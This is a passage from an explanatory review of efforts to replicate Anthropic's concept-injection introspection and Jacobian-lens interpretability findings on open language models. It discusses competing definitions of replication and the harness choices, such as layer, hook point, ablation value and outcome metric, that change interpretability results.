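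Lederman and Mahowald ran the experiment with 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50. On Qwen3-235B, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, and the correct naming rate from 1.3% to 13.9%. On Llama-3.1-405B, detection ranged from 4.3% to 31.7% and correct naming from 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect an injected thought in control trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

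These rates are higher than they would be under Lindsey's scoring. Lederman and Mahowald calculated them from coherent answers only, whereas Lindsey counted an incoherent answer as a failure. At some layers, they kept injection strengths at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. They also required a peak detection rate of at least 25%, which excluded strengths that worked badly, and told their judge to be lenient about identification.

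The models often repeated the same wrong guesses. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, a vector for "trumpets" should produce guesses related to music. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, and name the right concept only when continued steering makes the word appear in the answer.

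They tested this on Qwen by switching the vector off at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. In Lindsey's set-up the vector stays on while Claude answers, which could explain some of the cases where Claude names the concept correctly. Lindsey accepts this and regards the initial detection as the part that needs explaining.

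Macar and colleagues also measured detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. At strength 2, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections and both detected and named the concept in 4.6%, with no false positives. At strength 4, they divided 500 concepts into two groups by how often the model detected them. Detection averaged 66.1% in one group and 8.8% in the other, so a study that tests only a few concepts could get very different results depending on which ones it uses.

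The researchers traced detection to parts of the network that make the model answer "no" by default and switch off when earlier layers detect an unusual activation. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model can evidently detect many more injections than it normally reports.

### Does "yes" mean that the model noticed?

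Hahami and colleagues found that concept injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say yes to questions in general. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect strong injections at layer 0 with 97.3% accuracy. But the injection raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated.

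The next tasks couldn't be solved by a general bias towards answering "yes". When asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after the early layers. The fixed vector length may be part of the reason. Activations usually grow with depth because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector of the same length disturbs a late layer less.

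Zou and colleagues' design avoids that problem. The model sees ten labelled tokens and must give the label of the disturbed one or answer "none". Averaged over six kinds of label, Llama-3.1-8B found the right token 44% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 66%. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough to produce this accuracy. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in calibration, so the 44% and 66% describe favourable cases. Llama also did poorly on undisturbed runs, correctly answering "none" in only 13% of them when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

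*Introspection or entropy?* extends the comparison with factual questions to 14 models. On average, injection shifted answers towards "yes" by the same amount on the detection question as on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. In individual models, the shift on the detection question ranged from 4.14 logits larger to 2.83 logits smaller. The post's proposed explanation is that injection makes models less certain, which moves a confident "no" towards "yes" and a confident "yes" towards "no". Plots of each question's shift against its starting point before injection support this, but a test with reversed questions gave mixed results for individual models.

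The average is weaker evidence against detection than it looks, because it covers seven depths, including the last layer, and Lindsey's effect peaked sharply at one depth. The comparison also has a problem if the post's explanation is right and confident answers move furthest. "Is the Earth flat?" then has more room to move than a question the model is less sure about, so an equal shift would mean that the detection question had moved more than its starting point predicts.

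Another test injected one concept and asked about a different one. Models were no more likely to say yes when the question named the injected concept. The post treats this as evidence against introspection, which it takes to require that the model represent which thought it has. But Lederman and Mahowald's account also predicts this result. The two studies largely agree that the models don't know what the injection is about, but differ over whether noticing the injection counts as introspection.

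Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. They report that its middle-to-late layers contained information about the answer, which neither account predicts. The logit lens at layer 62 gave the correct answer 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A simple bias toward saying the concept's name can't explain this, because the steering was off by then and the answer was a number.

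This result has limits. It comes from the best of 24 prompts and from a layer before the output. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, their account of the same project, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say they could not get the model to name the concept in a free answer, which Claude had done. Lederman and Mahowald add that information can persist in the activations without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

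The detection result depends just as much on the prompt. With the plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and quoted Lindsey's abstract, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

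In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, a reader pointed out that its results seemed to conflict with this group's earlier work. The post's author replied that the post covered far more models and concepts, and measured logits instead of probabilities. A member of the group then objected that the post's code keeps steering every position after the injection starts, which adds noise and makes it impossible to tell whether a model has identified the concept or the vector has directly caused it to output the word.

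The objection is right about naming, but it needs some adjustment for the yes-or-no tests. They use only the first token of the answer, so steering during the rest of the answer can't affect them. The vector is still active while the model processes the question, though, and a test that removes it before then could give a different result. The point about probabilities also has some merit. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the probability of "yes" hardly changed on factual questions, but a probability near zero can stay near zero even when the logits shift considerably.

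### The null result on Llama-3.1-405B

The independent researcher wanted to know whether any sufficiently large model with post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) would show Lindsey's effect. They chose Llama-3.1-405B as the closest open match for Opus and expected a weaker effect. They injected vectors for "love" and "all caps" at layer 84 of 126, the same relative depth that had worked in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied the four scoring criteria.

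None of the 400 injection trials succeeded, and none of the 80 control trials gave a false positive. There were 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt set-up, with two concepts and five strengths. The total therefore implies two set-ups, so only 200 of the trials can have used Lindsey's. There were also no successes in a finer search of strengths or in runs at layers 70, 90 and 100. The text stayed coherent under weak injections but didn't show the concept, which appeared only when injections were strong enough to make the text incoherent. Strong injections of "all caps", for example, produced long strings of the word "caps".

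The researcher inferred, while stressing that they held the view weakly, that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training in its largest models, and probably from the Assistant character that this training creates. They considered the more general claim about large post-trained models falsified. They also disclosed three deviations that might explain the failure:

- **FP8 weights.** The model ran with its weights compressed to eight bits each, because the researcher couldn't afford the hardware for the 16-bit version. Compression might distort the directions in the residual stream.
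- **The injection code.** The researcher used vllm-lens, a tool for changing activations in models that run on the vLLM serving software. Anthropic's code may differ in some detail that matters.
- **Two concepts.** Lindsey's rate of about 20% comes from 50.

The strings of "caps" show that the injection reached the model and carried roughly the right meaning, but the harness could still have used the wrong positions or scale, and compression could have removed some finer structure. The choice of concepts is a larger problem than the researcher suggests. Neither "all caps" nor "love" is among the 50 words in Lindsey's main experiment. "All caps" is the paper's opening example, for which Lindsey chose the prompts and strength by hand, and "love" is on a list of control words for a different experiment. Detection varied so much between concepts on Gemma that two unlucky choices could produce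 a null result on their own.

The choice of layer may matter more than any of these deviations. Lederman and Mahowald tested the same Llama model and got their best results at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through. Their detection rate was lowest at layer 70, and their naming rate was lowest at layer 80, at 0.7% of coherent answers. The researcher followed the paper closely and copied the depth that worked in Claude, so the null result comes entirely from layers 70 to 100, a poor range for Llama. At a rate of 0.7%, 400 coherent trials would give about three successes, and many of the 400 were not coherent, so the two studies are compatible.

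This comparison contradicts the inference about Anthropic's post-training, at least in its specific form. Llama-3.1-405B does detect injections under other settings, and so do Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In the list of caveats, the researcher describes the work by Macar and colleagues as a study of Anthropic models, which may have made the Anthropic explanation look better supported than it was.

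The broader idea that post-training matters has good support. Lindsey found no net detection in base models. Macar and colleagues tested published checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. Detection without false positives first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not produce it. DPO is a public method, so the ability doesn't require anything unique to Anthropic. Anthropic's training may still make it stronger, since the final DPO checkpoint detected and named only 3.5% of concepts.

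In the comments on the null result, a reader asked the researcher about *Introspection or entropy?*, which attributes apparent introspection to uncertainty and leftover steering. The researcher liked the explanation but replied that a study without an Anthropic model can't support conclusions about Anthropic's post-training. They said the decisive test would be to inject one concept into Claude and ask about another, which only Anthropic could do. The reader agreed, but thought it suggestive that large open models have about the same false-positive rate as Opus 4.1.

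The researcher's reply applies equally to their own experiment, which tested one Llama model and no Claude models. The false-positive rates don't help much either, because they are close to zero in both cases and a model that always answers "no" would score the same.

### Separating the model, the harness and the measure

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-405B, so the difference in their results on that model must come from the harness, the concepts or the scoring. The easiest test is to run the code that produced the null result at layer 30 with some of Lindsey's 50 words. If successes appear, neither FP8 nor vllm-lens was preventing them. If they don't, running the same words with 16-bit weights would test whether compression is the cause, and scoring Lederman and Mahowald's saved answers by Lindsey's instructions would show how much of their success depends on a lenient judge.

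Lederman and Mahowald and *Introspection or entropy?* both tested Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, at the same strengths and perhaps with related code. Lederman and Mahowald found that injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple factual questions, while the post found that it generally shifted answers to such questions towards "yes". An obvious possible cause is the difference in measures, since Lederman and Mahowald read the middle layers with the logit lens and the post used the model's output. Computing both measures from the same runs, separately for each layer, would test this explanation.

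Settling the dispute over identification requires changing the harness. Someone could repeat the post's mismatched questions on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, once with the vector on throughout and once with it removed before the question. If the model favours the right concept only in the second case, continued steering was hiding its ability to identify the concept. If it favours the right concept in neither case, the list of nine concepts or the earlier readout layer probably explains why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more identification.

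Comparing open models with Claude is harder because the model, the harness and the post-training all change at once. Anthropic could run the published code from Macar and colleagues on Opus 4.1, changing only what Anthropic's own software requires. A rate near 20% would make the harness an unlikely reason for the gap between Claude and the open models.

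## Which of these repetitions count as replications?

By some definitions, everyone who repeated the two Anthropic studies attempted a replication, and by others nobody did. The definitions differ in what a repetition has to keep from the original. Some concern the code, data or procedure, and two concern what you could learn from the result.

### Same code, same data or same procedure

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have obtained. Its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) calls a result "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the author's own artefacts, and "replicated" when the group develops its artefacts completely independently. Many of the repetitions described above fall between the two, because people borrowed some parts and wrote others.

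Under the rules for awarding artefact badges, a successful partial reimplementation counts as "reproduced", however much of the code is new. *FSE 2021 Artifact Evaluation Track* (Abrahão, Mendez and Louridas, 2021) reprints these rules for a software engineering conference. A "reproduced" result only has to come from a study "using, in part, artifacts provided by the original authors", while a "replicated" result must be obtained without any author-supplied artefacts. sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide to artefact evaluation, has the same wording for "reproduced".

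This definition can have odd results. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* counts input datasets as artefacts, so someone who writes all the code but types in the 50 words from Lindsey's appendix has arguably used an author-supplied artefact, and has only "reproduced" the result. The experimenter who tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 wrote a new lens but checked it against Anthropic's code. Read literally, the definition also rules out "replicated" here, although the checks make the work more trustworthy.

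ACM swapped the two terms in 2020 to match other fields, so an earlier paper may use "replicated" for what ACM now calls "reproduced". Abrahão and colleagues reprint the new definitions but shortly afterward explain the badges with the names reversed. Both badges require success, so ACM has no label for an attempt that fails.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are new. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, while replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question and each obtain their own data. According to the report, reproduced results should agree almost exactly in many cases. Replicated results only have to be consistent given the uncertainty in what the studies measure,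 and whether a result has been replicated may be a matter of degree.

These definitions don't fit a rewritten harness very well. Running a new harness on the same open model with the same prompts isn't reproduction, because the code is different. Whether it is replication depends on whether the data are the prompts, which haven't changed, or the model's recorded answers, which every run produces afresh. If the model changes too, a third term from the report, generalizability, may fit better. It means the extent to which results apply in other contexts or populations.

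For the journal ReScience, by contrast, replication means writing new software from the published description. *JLence* fits this definition because its developer wrote all the code from a description in a blog post. Lederman and Mahowald's work fits less well because they built on Parikh's code. ReScience's definition is useful because when two independently written programs agree, a bug in one of them is unlikely to have produced the result.

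Psychologists use a different distinction, between direct and conceptual replications. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* explains that a direct replication follows the original protocol exactly, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different method, such as another way of measuring the outcome. LeBel and colleagues instead grade replications by how closely they follow the original. A replication that uses new code can still be direct if the code carries out the same procedure. Zou and colleagues' task of finding the disturbed token is a conceptual replication because it measures something different from Lindsey's question.

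### What would a failure tell you?

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, reject definitions of replication that depend on repeating a procedure. Suppose researchers want to repeat an English-language study from the United States with Tagalog speakers in the Philippines. They will probably have to translate the materials, and a rule about repeating the procedure doesn't tell them how much else they may change.

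Nosek and Errington define a replication as a study in which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. Agreement must raise confidence in the claim and disagreement must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. If a negative result wouldn't make researchers less confident, they are only testing whether the finding generalises. Nosek and Errington think this is true of many so-called conceptual replications, where researchers take a success as support for the claim and a failure as, at most, a limit on where it applies.

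By this definition, a replication can use a rewritten harness as long as people would count a failure to reproduce the result as evidence against the claim. If nobody has tested the harness, people would naturally suspect the harness instead, so the study could only have supported the claim.

Nosek and Errington still see copying the original procedures as an interim solution when a theory is too vague to predict which conditions matter. Interpretability is in much the same position, since nobody can work out from theory the layer at which a model should notice an injected thought. But copying a setting is useful only if it has the same effect in the new model. The independent researcher who used Claude's relative depth in Llama-3.1-405B ended up in a poor range of layers.

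Machery (2020) gives the other purpose-based definition in *What Is a Replication?*, which divides an experiment into fixed and random components. Lecture slides from Psicostat give a study's participants as an example of a random component, because the experimenter samples them from a population. A replication samples the random components again to find out how reliable the original experiment is.

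In concept injection, the words are a natural random component, since Lindsey's claim isn't about "bread" in particular. Lederman and Mahowald resampled in this sense when they tested 821 concepts. Adding αv to the residual stream is more plausibly a fixed component. A correct rewrite of the harness keeps this treatment the same, but a rewrite that steers one token instead of the whole answer changes it and is therefore a different experiment.

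Repeating a Claude experiment on Llama is a replication if the original claim was about a population of language models, with Claude as one sample, but a new experiment if the claim was about Claude specifically. Machery's definition alone doesn't settle which case applies, because that depends on the original claim.

Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery's account adds little to existing accounts of what replication is for and restricts generalisation too much. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication and calls Machery's alternative a misleading "semantic shift". The distinction is useful for concept injection because it separates studies that Machery's definition can treat alike. If Claude is a fixed component, his definition excludes both the test on Llama-3.1-405B,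 which gave a null result using Lindsey's question and scoring, and Zou and colleagues' study, which replaced them.

In *Against Replication*, Munger criticizes Nosek and Errington's redefinition of "replication", considering it a "more radical move" than practical reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data. Munger sees the new definition as a way to reconcile the reality of social science with the ideals of natural science. A similar suspicion is reasonable in interpretability, because researchers who can't access the original model have an obvious interest in a definition that doesn't require it.

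### Classifying the studies

None of the repetitions in the table used the original model. Under the National Academies' definitions, they are all tests of generalizability, and also attempts at replication if the original question was about language models in general. Under Machery's definition, none of them is a replication if Claude is a fixed component. Under ReScience's definition, the repetitions with a rewritten harness are the best candidates for replications.

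The ACM column gives the label each repetition would get if it obtained the main results. The last column applies Nosek and Errington's definition to the broad claim that large language models have the property. The GPT-2 repetition had no intervention, so its harness entry refers to the lens code.

| Repetition | Original model? | Harness | Same outcome measure? | ACM label if successful | Psychology's label, leaving aside the model | Nosek and Errington |
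|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jacobian lens** | | | | | | |
| Nanda and colleagues | No (Qwen) | Rewritten | Partly | Replicated | Mixed | Generalisability test |
| *JLence* | No (Qwen, Gemma) | Rewritten | Partly | Replicated | Mixed | Generalisability test |
| GPT-2 | No | Rewritten | Not for the main claim | Reproduced | Conceptual | Neither |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Lens code original, injection code new | Changed partway | Reproduced | Conceptual | Neither |
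| **Concept injection** | | | | | | |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | No (Qwen) | Rewritten with a steering library | No | Reproduced | Conceptual | Generalisability test |
| Lederman and Mahowald | No (Qwen, Llama) | Borrowed | Nearly | Reproduced | Direct | Replication |
| Macar and colleagues | No (mainly Gemma) | Rewritten | Nearly | Neither (shares an author) | Direct | Generalisability test |
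| Hahami and colleagues | No (Llama) | Rewritten | No | Reproduced | Conceptual | Generalisability test |
| Independent researcher | No (Llama) | Rewritten | Yes | Reproduced | Direct | Replication as planned, doubtful since |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | No (14 models) | Borrowed | Mostly not | Probably reproduced | Conceptual | Replication |
| Zou and colleagues | No (Qwen, Llama, Gemma) | Rewritten | No | Neither (new task) | Conceptual | Generalisability test |

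The last column involves the most judgement, and Nosek and Errington accept that people will disagree about which studies are replications. The table lists most studies of small and medium-sized models as generalisability tests because their failures are easy to attribute to the model's size. *JLence* gives this explanation for its failure to find selectivity.

The GPT-2 repetition is neither a replication nor a generalisability test of the main claim, because it tested how well the lens predicts the next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the lens does this poorly. The Llama-3.3-70B repetition first produced a result that could have counted against the paper, but the experimenter then moved the workspace boundary until the result agreed with the paper.

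The entry for Nanda and colleagues may look harsh, since their review describes the paper's core claims as replicated, but they counted their successes in favour of the claims and hardly counted their failures against them. Their explanations for the failed and ambiguous results may all be correct. However, Nosek and Errington warn that people who decide what counts as a replication after seeing the results can dismiss the failures and keep the successes. If the group had said beforehand that a model as capable as Qwen 3.6 27B should plan its rhymes, the failure on poetry would have been a real problem for the claim.

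### Which findings should carry over to another model?

Changing the model has often made more difference than rewriting the code. *JLence* used entirely new code and closely matched the blog post's results on a model of the same size. However, its France-to-China swap passed the Germany control on one model and failed it on two others. The apparent detection advantage in *Introspection or entropy?* also reversed from one model to another.

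A failure on a new model counts against the original claim only if the claim implies that the new model should show the effect. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- **Function:** both models have components that do the same job, wherever they are.
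- **Position:** the components are at a similar depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to the same region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

Trott would accept that two models share a mechanism in the most basic sense if they do the same thing, even at different depths.

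To see which of these hold in practice, Trott studied attention heads, the units within a layer that bring in information from other positions. A 1-back head attends mainly to the previous token. Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to that token in Pythia, a family of open models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting values, and Trott tested each version at 16 points in training.

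The heads appeared at about the same time in all four sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in their strongest 1-back attention during training. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement between sizes.

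The study covered one simple kind of head in small models, and it measured what the heads attend to but not whether the models use them. Even so, the heads formed in different places in models that had the same training data and closely related designs. Claude and Llama have less in common, so there was little reason to expect the best layer for concept injection to be at the same relative depth in both. A fair test of whether Llama can detect injected thoughts has to include a search for the best layer in Llama.

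Trott also suggests that a mechanism is more likely to carry over if it works directly on tokens and helps the model predict the next one. The best example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes.

The Jacobian lens as a readout should do fairly well by this standard. Every language model has to turn its internal activations into tokens, so a method that follows this process has a good chance of working on other models. Noticing an injected vector, however, has no obvious use in predicting human text. In OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, which suggests that the ability depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. If so, failing to read intermediate concepts with the lens in a large open model would count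 more against Gurnee and colleagues' result than failing to find introspection in an open model would count against Lindsey's.

Scientists sometimes discover only later that a condition mattered. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that the vagus nerve releases a chemical that slows the heart. Later attempts to repeat it failed, including some of Loewi's own. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. The later attempts were tests under different conditions, although they had looked like replications. The null result on Llama-3.1-405B may be a similar case, in which the choice of layers mattered.

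Each explanation like this narrows the claim. If researchers attribute every failure on an open model to the model's size, its training or the layer, the claim eventually applies only to Claude.

### A strict or a broad definition?

The best argument for a strict definition, which counts only tests on the original model, is that most readers will assume it. Devezer et al. (2025), in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, describe a common understanding of replication as redoing the whole experiment to see whether the results are similar enough. Anyone who reads that concept injection "replicated" may reasonably conclude that somebody outside Anthropic checked the result on Claude. Nobody has, and successes on Gemma can't show whether a repeat test on Claude would produce Lindsey's success rate.

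But under a strict definition, outsiders could not replicate any result that needs access to a closed model's activations. A company could then protect its claims from failed replications by keeping the weights private. People could also dismiss negative results on open models as irrelevant, no matter how many there were or how careful the work was.

A broad definition avoids this by focusing on the claim. The titles of both Anthropic papers refer to language models in general. Nosek and Errington point out that any claim about a regularity in the world extends to cases nobody has observed yet. If Lindsey's finding applied only to particular versions of Claude, it would become a historical fact once Anthropic retired them. Testing other models is the only way to find out whether it applies more widely.

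A broad definition of replication makes the term less precise. "Replicated on an open model" could mean that Llama detects injections, that it can name the concept, or that Claude's original success rate is correct, and the evidence for each of these is very different. A broad definition also makes it easier to call a repetition a replication if it succeeds and a test of generalisability if it fails.

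The broad definition still suits these two cases better, provided that researchers name the claim they are testing and decide in advance what a failure would mean. The independent researcher came close to doing this. The researcher tested a general claim about large post-trained models and treated the failure as evidence against that claim, but did not conclude that Lindsey was wrong about Claude.

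## Which details of a harness change the result?

The null result on Llama-3.1-405B may be due to which layers the experimenter edited. A harness involves many such choices, and written descriptions often don't specify all of them, so two programmers can follow the same description correctly and still run different experiments.

| Choice | Wording in a paper | Two harnesses that fit it |
|---|---|---|
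| Layer | "Layer 38" | The 38th layer, or 38% of the way through |
| Hook point | "At layer 16" | Before layer 16 adds to the residual stream, or after |
| Token positions | "On the prompt" | Every token, or only the question |
| Persistence | "We steer the model" | Only while it reads the prompt, or also while it writes |
| Strength | "Strength 4" | Four times a vector of length 1, or four times the vector as computed |
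| Replacement value | "We ablate the head" | Zeros, or the head's average output |
| Precision | Often nothing | 32-bit numbers, or 16-bit |
| Outcome measure | "87% recovered" | A ratio of averages, or an average of ratios |

### Layers, positions and generation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens paper, gives layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth. The proposed workspace starts at about layer 38, which is layer 24 in a 64-layer model. Someone who used that model's actual layer 38 would start 59% of the way through and miss the first third of the workspace.

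The hook point is the place within a layer where the code reads or changes the activation. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* at first captured the input to each layer instead of the output, which gives the lens for the neighbouring layer. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens (1 means that two vectors or matrices point the same way). Two correct lenses for Olmo, fitted to different sets of 25 passages, had a similarity of 0.987. The mistake therefore had a larger effect than sampling noise, but one small enough to be mistaken for it. A shift of one layer may hardly matter for a readout, but it matters more for an intervention that works only in a narrow range of layers.

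Token positions may explain why swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language of the continuation in *JLence* but not in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question's tokens. The *JLence* README attributes the difference to model size and doesn't give the positions of its swap. If its harness also made the swap at the tokens of the passage or the generated text, the model was working from activations in which "French" had replaced "Spanish" throughout, so a French continuation would be unsurprising. Repeating the test with the swap restricted to the question would take less compute than trying a larger model.

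Whether the edit continues during generation is a separate choice. Language models usually store some intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them for each new one, so an edit to the prompt keeps influencing the text even if the harness doesn't edit the new tokens. If the harness does edit the new tokens, it also affects each one directly. Lederman and Mahowald removed this direct effect by switching the concept vector off after the question. Because earlier results are stored, only the newest token passes through the layers at each step after the prompt. Code that edits "the last position" will therefore edit every new token, whether or not the programmer intended this.

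An edit can also fade or return as the activations pass through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues represented the unstated middle step of a two-step question as a vector and swapped only the part outside the J-space, their proposed workspace. This changed the answer as intended in 28% of 90 questions. The rate fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the swapped concept back into the J-space. A harness that didn't hold these coordinates fixed would make the part outside the J-space look much more important.

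Steering strength depends on the vector's length and how many times the code adds it. The paper's formula adds αv, where v is the token's vector as computed. *Jacobian Lens Playground* first scales the vector to length 1, then adds it at every layer the user selects. If v has length 0.5 and α = 4, the paper's formula adds a vector of length 2, while the playground adds one of length 4 at each layer. Because the residual stream carries additions forward, selecting ten layers in the playground gives a total length of roughly 40. The number of layers also sets the strength of an ablation. The paper's light, medium and heavy ablations all remove ten token vectors at each position and differ only in the range of layers.

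### What goes in place of the original activation?

Much of the controlled evidence on these choices comes from activation patching, the kind of experiment that turned Paris into Rome in the Louvre example. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) studies a version with three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and then on a corrupted version that no longer leads to "Paris". The third run uses the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from the clean run. If the model then answers "Paris" again, that component matters.

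Researchers had corrupted prompts in two main ways, either adding a lot of random noise to the vectors for a phrase such as "Eiffel Tower" or replacing the phrase with a similar one, such as "Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward blocks at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its middle layers. With replaced words, the peak was hard to see. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing words gave clearer results than adding noise.

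A second task suggests why the methods disagree. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the name into the answer. On clean prompts, they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reversed the roles of the two names, while noise left the heads' attention split between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of the heads that control the name movers. This brought back the full effect after a replacement (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove, probably because such inputs did not occur in the model's training.

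The outcome measure mattered as much. Zhang and Nanda restored activations at each token of the subject and compared the total effect at its last token with the effect at its middle tokens. These are the ratios:

| Corruption | Probability of the right answer | Logit difference between right and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters more than four times as much as the middle tokens in the top left cell, but less than them in the bottom right cell. The model and prompts are the same in both, so a claim that the model recalls facts at the last token depends heavily on two choices that a methods section might cover in half a sentence.

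Using probability as the metric can also miss components that make the answer worse. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. After the replacement, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected, but its effect was −0.022. Zhang and Nanda did detect it with the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

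Two other details changed the results: whether layers were restored together and which words were corrupted. Restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects, so a joint result can exaggerate how much any one layer does. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three name movers with almost every method, while corrupting the second "John" missed most of them.

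Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, using the logit difference, and trying single layers first. Their largest model had about 6 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may be different in current models. Probability can't fall below zero in any model, because that limit is part of its definition.

### One circuit, many scores

A circuit is a set of components, and sometimes the connections between them, that supposedly does most of the work on a task. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything else and measuring how much of the model's behaviour survives, a score known as faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind such a score:

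- how finely to divide the model (into whole layers or single neurons, for instance);
- whether to ablate components, connections or entire paths;
- what value to put in place of the original activation;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

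They then rescored the best-known circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses for the John and Mary sentences. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got scores below 0% and above 100% by varying the method. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score, and ablating at every position lowered it. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average also lowered it, although this difference was statistically significant only for components. Ablating specific connections at specific positions, the method that best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. Including more prompts in the average also raised the score.

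The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The researchers who found the John and Mary circuit averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

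Two ablation methods can give different circuits without either being wrong. Miller and colleagues show this using tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The only information that matters on one of its connections is each token's position. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out. Earlier work had counted three circuit-finding algorithms as imperfect because they used or approximated replacement, while the answer key was based on zeroing. With a matching answer key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

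The replacement value therefore helps define the question. If a replicator's harness inserts averages where the original inserted zeros, finding a different circuit doesn't necessarily mean the replication failed, since the two harnesses may be testing different tasks.

Scores outside the expected range also appear in later work. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 0.07 for a circuit in Gemma and 3.48 for one in Pythia-70m, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. For Pythia, the researchers automatically included the embedding and the first layer's features in the circuit. When they lowered the threshold for including other features, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly. Anyone who repeats this work with a slightly different threshold, or who automatically includes different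 parts of the model, should expect a different score.

### What MIB standardises

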